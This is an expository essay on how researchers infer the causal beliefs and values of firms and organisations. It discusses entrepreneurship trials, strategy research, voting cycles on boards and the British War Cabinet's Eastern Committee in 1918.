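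The first trial found more pivots among trained founders, while an earlier version of the replication, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published pattern could explain both results. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training makes founders search more efficiently and doubt their ideas more, but they developed this explanation after seeing the results, so another trial would have to test it.

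Camuffo and colleagues count abandoning an idea as a benefit because it frees money and time for better ones. But once a founder abandons an idea, nobody can see whether it would have worked. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, summarises one in which trained firms were no more likely to start earning revenue within a year and a half but had higher average revenue. The gain must therefore have come from higher revenue among the firms that earned any.

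These trials are good evidence that the training as a whole helps. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from stating causal links, because the treated founders also learned to test their ideas more carefully.

In *Occam's Razor is a Theory*, Singell isolates the causal links, but only in simulations. A simulated firm makes ten choices, and the payoff from each depends on three of the others. The firm tries strategies over 100 rounds, using a mental model that contains some of the choices. If the model is associative, the firm treats these choices as a bundle and picks the combination that has done best on average. If the model is causal, the firm puts the choices in order, picks the best option for the first, then the best option for the second given the first, and so on. For example, the founder of an AI cancer-detection company might choose her data first and then a training method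 to suit it.

An associative model of M choices has M(M − 1) possible links, since either choice in a pair could affect the other. A causal model has half as many, so four choices give 6 links instead of 12. Firms with causal models found better strategies at every size Singell tested. When each choice depended on at least five of the other nine, the causal models were less accurate than the associative ones but still led to better strategies. Singell concludes that causal models have the advantage because they are simpler.

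However, the simulated firms put their choices in a random order, so they had no knowledge of what caused what. They may have done better only because they decided one thing at a time, which a company could do without any causal theory. Singell's measure of accuracy also gives higher scores to models with few links when most possible links do not exist. In the simulation with ten choices and three dependencies each, a model with no links would be the most accurate by this measure.

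### What an average says about one firm

Even a well-run trial gives an average over many firms. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* (2026) argues that such averages are of little use to someone designing a unique strategy. A government that subsidises bed nets can accept that the subsidy fails for some people if it works on average. But a founder usually names her company only once, so she cannot spread the risk over many companies.

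Belenzon, Chatterji and Daley found that European companies named after their founders had a return on assets about three percentage points higher than others. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* reanalyses data from 2010 with a machine-learning method that estimates a separate effect for each firm. The average effect was positive, but 39% of the firm-level estimates were negative. A regression on the firms' recorded characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in these estimates, so it gave founders little help in predicting whether the effect for their own firm would be positive or negative.

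The 39% is the share of companies whose names had a negative estimated effect, not the share whose names harmed them. Nobody can observe the same company under two names, so the method has to estimate each effect from similar firms. These estimates contain errors, so some companies with negative estimates could have benefited from their names.

An average can also be useful for a one-time decision. In an illustration from the same paper, using the founder's name helps three firms by 0.4 each and harms two by 0.1 each, an average gain of 0.2. A founder who doesn't know which group her firm is in should expect a gain of 0.2. She takes a risk, but her expected gain is the same whether or not she can repeat the choice. The average becomes less relevant once she knows something particular about her firm, such as that local customers distrust her family.

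The argument is stronger when the effect of one choice depends on others. Buying shops may have been good for Luxottica because it had fashionable brands to sell in them, but bad for a maker of plain frames. The average effect across both kinds of company would not describe the effect on either. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* accepts that averages can be useful for routine decisions that many firms face, and recommends research on which choices work well together.

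It also endorses the trials of scientific training, because they test a method that founders can use to build their own causal models. But the results of these trials are averages too. A founder who knows that the training helped 759 firms on average has a reason to try it, but she cannot tell from that average whether it will improve her own strategy.

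## Can an organisation's causal beliefs and values be read from what it does?

The trials of scientific training compared hundreds of firms, but someone who wants to understand one organisation usually has only a record of what it did and some of the documents its staff wrote. Scholars of management and politics have worked with such material since the 1970s and have disagreed about what to collect and what can be inferred from it.

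### Patterns, theories-in-use and cognitive maps

Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, thought the usual definition of strategy, as a plan made in advance, kept researchers from studying strategies nobody had planned. *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) instead defines a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" and applies this definition to the car maker Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and to American policy in Vietnam. For *Tracking Strategies*, Mintzberg studied organisations over spans of three or four decades, and in one case a century and a half.

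This method describes an organisation's behaviour without inferring beliefs or values. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Mintzberg's 5 Ps for Strategy* explains that consistent behaviour counts as a strategy whether or not anyone intended it. So if the foundation has paid stipends for twenty years, stipends are its strategy whether account B is right, account V is right, or the trustees have never thought about it.

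Mintzberg later wrote of a stream of actions instead of decisions, a change that matters because an organisation can act without anyone having decided that it should. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, quote an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." They also repeat a story about another car company, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had. Someone may have made a speculative clay model, someone else may have seen what it would take to build it, and thousands of small choices about bumpers and advertising may have led to its introduction.

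The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön tried to infer both beliefs and values. They distinguished a person's espoused theory, which he gives when asked how he would act, from his theory-in-use, which governs what he does. According to the profile *Chris Argyris*, a theory-in-use has three parts: variables that people try to keep within acceptable limits, actions meant to keep them there, and the consequences of those actions. These correspond roughly to values, interventions and causal beliefs. *Resource papers in action research* defines a theory-in-use as the world view and values that behaviour implies, so an observer has to infer both from the same conduct, and the ambiguity between beliefs and values remains. In an example from *Chris Argyris*, someone rushes out of the office and explains that a client has a crisis, when he may be bored with his paperwork. An observer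 could test this by checking whether he also rushes out when his work is interesting.

Argyris and Schön also described how people respond when an action fails. In single-loop learning, they change the action but keep their goals. In double-loop learning, they question the goals too. If stipends fail to raise attendance and the foundation tries school buses, it probably still wants attendance. If it stops counting attendance and starts testing pupils, the trustees may have changed their goals, or they may have wanted learning all along and stopped believing that attendance leads to it. Argyris reported that nearly everyone in his studies acted to win and to avoid embarrassment, whatever they professed, but he and his associates did most of this research themselves.

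Axelrod (1976), in *Structure of decision*, studied what decision makers say rather than what they do. His cognitive maps are graphs of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem. The researcher goes through a document and draws an arrow for each causal claim, marked + if the cause raises the effect and − if it lowers it. The researcher then works out what the map implies for a choice by multiplying the signs along each path from the action to something the decision maker wants. Suppose the trustees have written that stipends raise attendance, that attendance raises learning, that stipends raise food prices, and that higher prices harm poor families. The path to learning is positive and the path to poor families' welfare is negative, so the map does not settle whether the trustees should pay stipends. Ehrig, Jost and Warglien, in *A Formal Framework for Strategic Representations and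 Conceptual Reorganization*, find such maps extremely interesting but object that they have no coherent formal structure. The maps also include values only where someone stated them.

### Why there may be no single pair to find

Argyris and Schön wrote that each member of an organisation has his or her own incomplete image of the theory the whole organisation follows. These images need not fit together. Suppose a board of three people chooses among programmes X, Y and Z by majority vote. Anna ranks them X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carla ranks them Z, X, Y. Anna and Carla prefer X to Y, Anna and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X. A utility function for the board would therefore need

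U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z) > U(X),

which is impossible. Adding beliefs does not help, because expected utilities are numbers too and cannot form a circle either.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. A board can easily miss them because it usually votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third. The table shows the result of each order of voting.

| First vote | Second vote | Programme adopted | Ranking an observer would infer |
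|---|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | Z beats X | Z | Z, X, Y |
| Y beats Z | X beats Y | X | X, Y, Z |
| Z beats X | Y beats Z | Y | Y, Z, X |

Whoever sets the agenda determines the result. An observer who attended only one meeting would notice nothing odd and would attribute a single member's ranking to the whole board. That would be Carla's ranking in the top row, Anna's in the middle row and Ben's in the bottom row.

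An observer who saw the board vote on all three pairs of programmes, and assumed noisy rationality, would make a different mistake and conclude that the board does not care which programme it runs, even though every member does. The observer would conclude this because equal utilities make the three results most probable.

Many boards will not have this problem. If members disagree only about how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to his or her own ideal, majority votes match the preferences of the member whose ideal is in the middle, so they do not cycle. An observer can then treat the board as if that member decided alone.

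### Members who agree about ends

Anna, Ben and Carla could produce the same cycle even if all of them wanted only that children learn. They would just need different causal beliefs:

| Believed chance that a child learns | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An observer who explained their votes by a conflict of values would be looking for a disagreement that does not exist.

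Voting on the causal links instead does not solve the problem. Suppose Anna believes that stipends raise attendance and that attendance raises learning. Ben accepts only the first link, and Carla only the second. Each link has a majority of two to one, so the minutes could record that the board believes in both. But only Anna thinks that stipends lead to learning, so the board rejects stipends by two to one. An observer who read the minutes would attribute a different causal model to the board than one who saw the vote on stipends.

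Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List listed several reasonable-looking conditions for merging causal models and proved that no method satisfies them all. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) respond to this result by merging only compatible models. In the strictest version of compatibility, two models must agree about how the variables they share affect one another, and for each shared variable one model must be able to serve as the authority on what determines it.

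Suppose one adviser has a model of how stipends and family income affect attendance, and another has a model of how attendance and teacher training affect learning. Attendance is the only variable in both models. The second adviser takes it as given, so the merged model uses the first adviser's equation for it. The merged model keeps both advisers' conclusions. It also predicts how much children would learn if the foundation paid stipends and trained teachers at once, which neither adviser could predict alone.

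Anna, Ben and Carla's models are not compatible, because they disagree about whether particular arrows exist. Alrajeh and colleagues found that real experts' models often fail the strict test too, so they offer looser versions of it and a way to split models so that a policymaker can merge the parts that agree. She then gives each remaining combination a probability, based on how reliable she thinks the experts are, and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each intervention is to work. A director who gave Anna's model a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each would give stipends an even chance of leading to learning. She would pay them if learning were worth more than twice what they cost, whereas the majority would reject them however little they cost. Whether an organisation made up of the same three people acts on a single causal model can therefore depend on whether a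 director weighs their views or they vote.

### Obstacles in the record

Even if one person decides everything, organisations seldom repeat a strategic decision. The trustees' choice of stipends over training was only slightly more likely under account V than under account B (0.82 against 0.73), so an observer who started from even odds would have to see it more than 25 times in a row to be 95% sure of account V. Mintzberg's studies cover enough years for that many repetitions, but an organisation's members, money and competitors all change over three decades.

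Files also usually leave out the options that staff dropped before the meeting. Langley and colleagues describe a father and daughter who could not decide how to furnish an apartment until the daughter spotted a black stool. Within an hour they had chosen black, white and grey furniture for the whole place. The stool was out of stock, so a researcher who checked only the receipts would not have learned that it had settled the decision. Records can likewise omit options the trustees turned down, which an observer needs to know to interpret their choice.

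An organisation's budget limits can be mistaken for its values. Suppose the foundation has committed its whole budget to programmes that bring children to school for $40 each. It would then refuse to spend $60 to bring one more child to school, even if it valued a child's attendance at $1,000, because the same money would otherwise bring one and a half children. To an observer, the refusal would seem to show that it values attendance at less than $60. Legal duties can also be mistaken for values. If a bequest requires the foundation to pay families, it will make the same payments as it would if it simply favoured stipends. How the trustees spend money that comes without conditions is better evidence of what they value.

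Langley and colleagues note that standard procedures exist to let an organisation act while deciding as little as possible. A procedure reflects the beliefs and values of whoever designed it, and that person may have left. If the foundation pays stipends every January because schools once charged fees in that month, the present trustees may not know the reason. An observer learns more about the trustees from the procedures they change.

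The people in charge may also not know what works. *Strategy Making Under Causal Ambiguity* uses "causal ambiguity" for cases where a decision maker can't tell what makes the firm succeed or fail. It recommends deliberate experiments, with tentative rules that the firm revises as results come in. Its data on computer firms generally support the idea that firms may enter new markets to find out where their assets are most useful. Like trustees who try training to learn whether it works, such a firm need not be confident that its move will succeed, and it may have no settled causal model for an observer to infer.

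Finally, an organisation may act to influence what others infer. Mintzberg's definitions of strategy include the ploy, a manoeuvre to outwit a competitor. For example, a company might buy land for a factory it does not intend to build, so that a rival will expect it to expand. *Contesting Mintzberg's five Ps for strategy* (2022) argues against a concept of strategy that combines such different things. An observer has to separate ploys from other kinds of strategy, because a ploy is evidence of what the company wants its rival to believe. Charities have a similar reason to do what their funders like to see. One check is to compare what an organisation does in front of its audience with what it does elsewhere. If the foundation pays stipends only in the districts its donors visit, it is probably paying them to please the donors.

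### A procedure for a single decision

An observer can still make progress with a single decision by working in this order:

1. List the options that were open at the time, including doing nothing. Cross out any that law, money or time ruled out.
2. Write down at least two pairs of causal beliefs and values that would each have led to the choice. If a group decided, allow for members who had different pairs.
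3. Find another past decision about which the pairs make different predictions, and write the predictions down before looking up what happened.
4. Compare the pairs with internal documents, starting with those from before the choice.
5. Report which pairs remain and what evidence would separate them.

Step 3 applies the tests described earlier, such as offering the end itself, to past events. According to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris and Schön similarly advised consultants to derive predictions from their map of a client's problem, check those predictions against practice and history, and change the map if they failed.

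### Britain and the Caucasus, 1918

The Eastern Committee of the British War Cabinet, which advised on Middle East policy, is a good test case because its minutes show who argued for what. Axelrod devoted a chapter of his book to its deliberations. At the end of 1918, when British troops were in the Caucasus, the committee discussed, among other questions, how much responsibility Britain should take for the region.

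The minutes help with step 1. In the Qatar Digital Library's *Papers of the War Cabinet's Eastern Committee*, one speaker wondered whether a power willing to take on Armenia would also take on the Caucasus, and admitted he did not know. In another exchange, Lord Robert Cecil told the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, that merely guarding the railway would be a different proposition. Britain could therefore leave, guard the railway, take responsibility for the whole region, or find another power to do so.

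Step 2 can start from two simple explanations of why someone might want Britain to stay. A member who wanted security would value India's safety and believe that a hostile power in the Caucasus would threaten it. A member who wanted expansion would value British control for its own sake, and might think it made little difference to India.

A government that wanted security and one that wanted expansion would disagree about handing the region to a friendly power, because that would achieve security at a lower cost but defeat the purpose of expansion. In 1919 the British government planned to let Italian troops take over. Suppose an observer judges that a government would do this with probability 0.8 if it wanted security and 0.3 if it wanted expansion. If the observer starts from even odds, the plan raises the probability that Britain wanted security to 0.73. But Britain was also short of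 men and money, which would make even an expansionist government readier to hand over the region. If that raises the 0.3 to 0.6, the probability that Britain wanted security is only 0.57.

A new Italian government then dropped the plan, and Britain withdrew most of its troops anyway. Neither explanation predicts the withdrawal, unless the drawbacks of staying had come to outweigh the value of either goal. Lord Curzon, who had chaired the committee, opposed withdrawing, so the government's conduct is poor evidence of what he wanted.

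The committee's arguments at step 4 are more revealing but still ambiguous. In the minutes from the Qatar Digital Library, one member was not much impressed by the claim that Britain had needed to go to Palestine to defend Egypt, because defending Palestine would mean going to Aleppo "or some such place". Someone who wants only to protect Egypt, but believes that each territory is safe only if Britain holds the next one, will keep advancing just like someone who wants territory. The first would stop at a desert or a sea, where advancing further would add nothing to the defence, while the second would keep going.

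Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, drew his own inference from the pattern. Curzon had spoken of Armenia and the Caucasus, and Montagu said that adding Arabia, Mesopotamia and possibly Persia made it all the worse. He found it extraordinary that "there is always some reason". The five cases were not independent, because a single belief, that any hostile power on the way to India was a danger, could have given Curzon a reason in every one. If they had been independent, each with an even chance of justifying British control on its merits, all five would have done so only one time in 32, which would have suggested that Curzon started from the conclusion.

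An observer could report that the government was willing to give up direct control of the Caucasus once it became expensive, and that members of the committee disagreed about the causal argument for holding more territory. The observer could not tell whether Curzon argued from the defence of India because it persuaded him or because he expected it to persuade his colleagues. The importance of the oil at Baku is also unclear, because both a security-minded and an expansionist government would have wanted it. To learn more about Curzon, one would look for a territory that mattered to the defence of India but offered no prospect of British control, and see how much he was willing to spend on it.

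### When documents add information

The committee's members sometimes chose their words with critics in mind. In the minutes from the Qatar Digital Library, a speaker says that two colleagues doubt a proposal for different reasons. One of them fears Britain will be accused of creating a protectorate in practice after giving up the right to declare one. The speaker then asks whether they can find a better word. The final text would leave out both the disagreement and the fear, so a cognitive map drawn from it would make the members' beliefs look simpler than they were.

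Japan's decision for war in 1941 provides more systematic evidence. Levi and Tetlock (1980), in *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, drew cognitive maps from the leaders' recorded statements and scored how complex their reasoning was. They expected the reasoning to become simpler as the crisis went on, but found only weak evidence of this. Statements in the liaison conferences, where the leaders worked out policy, were significantly less complex than those in the imperial conferences, where they presented it to the emperor for approval. The more elaborate reasoning may therefore have come after the choice. *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (1997) searched transcripts of these deliberations for attitudes to risk. That kind of analysis could confuse reasoning from before and after the choice if it mixed the two settings.

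Business plans often have a similar origin. *Rethinking strategic planning* imagines a chief executive who stays behind with the planner after a meeting and asks him to tidy up the decisions so they can tell everyone about them. Langley and colleagues give the example of board minutes that record a decision to build a factory, though the owner may have decided six months earlier while visiting the site.

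A document is evidence for one explanation only if it would have been less likely under the other. Suppose the foundation's annual report includes the claim that attendance leads to learning. If donors like to read this, the trustees might include it with probability 0.9 whether they want learning or attendance, so it isn't evidence of which they want. Now suppose that, in a private memo before the vote, the trustees predicted that training would do more for learning than stipends. They would write such a memo with probability 0.6, say, under account V, but only 0.1 under account B, where a trustee might be passing on someone else's forecast. If V and B were equally likely beforehand, the memo raises the probability of V to 0.86.

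Forecasts are most informative about an organisation's beliefs when it relies on them. If the trustees predict that stipends will raise attendance to 90%, and the foundation then buys desks for 90% of the district's children, the trustees probably believe the prediction. If it buys desks for only 60%, the observer should give the purchase more weight than the prediction, after checking that the budget would have covered the remaining desks.
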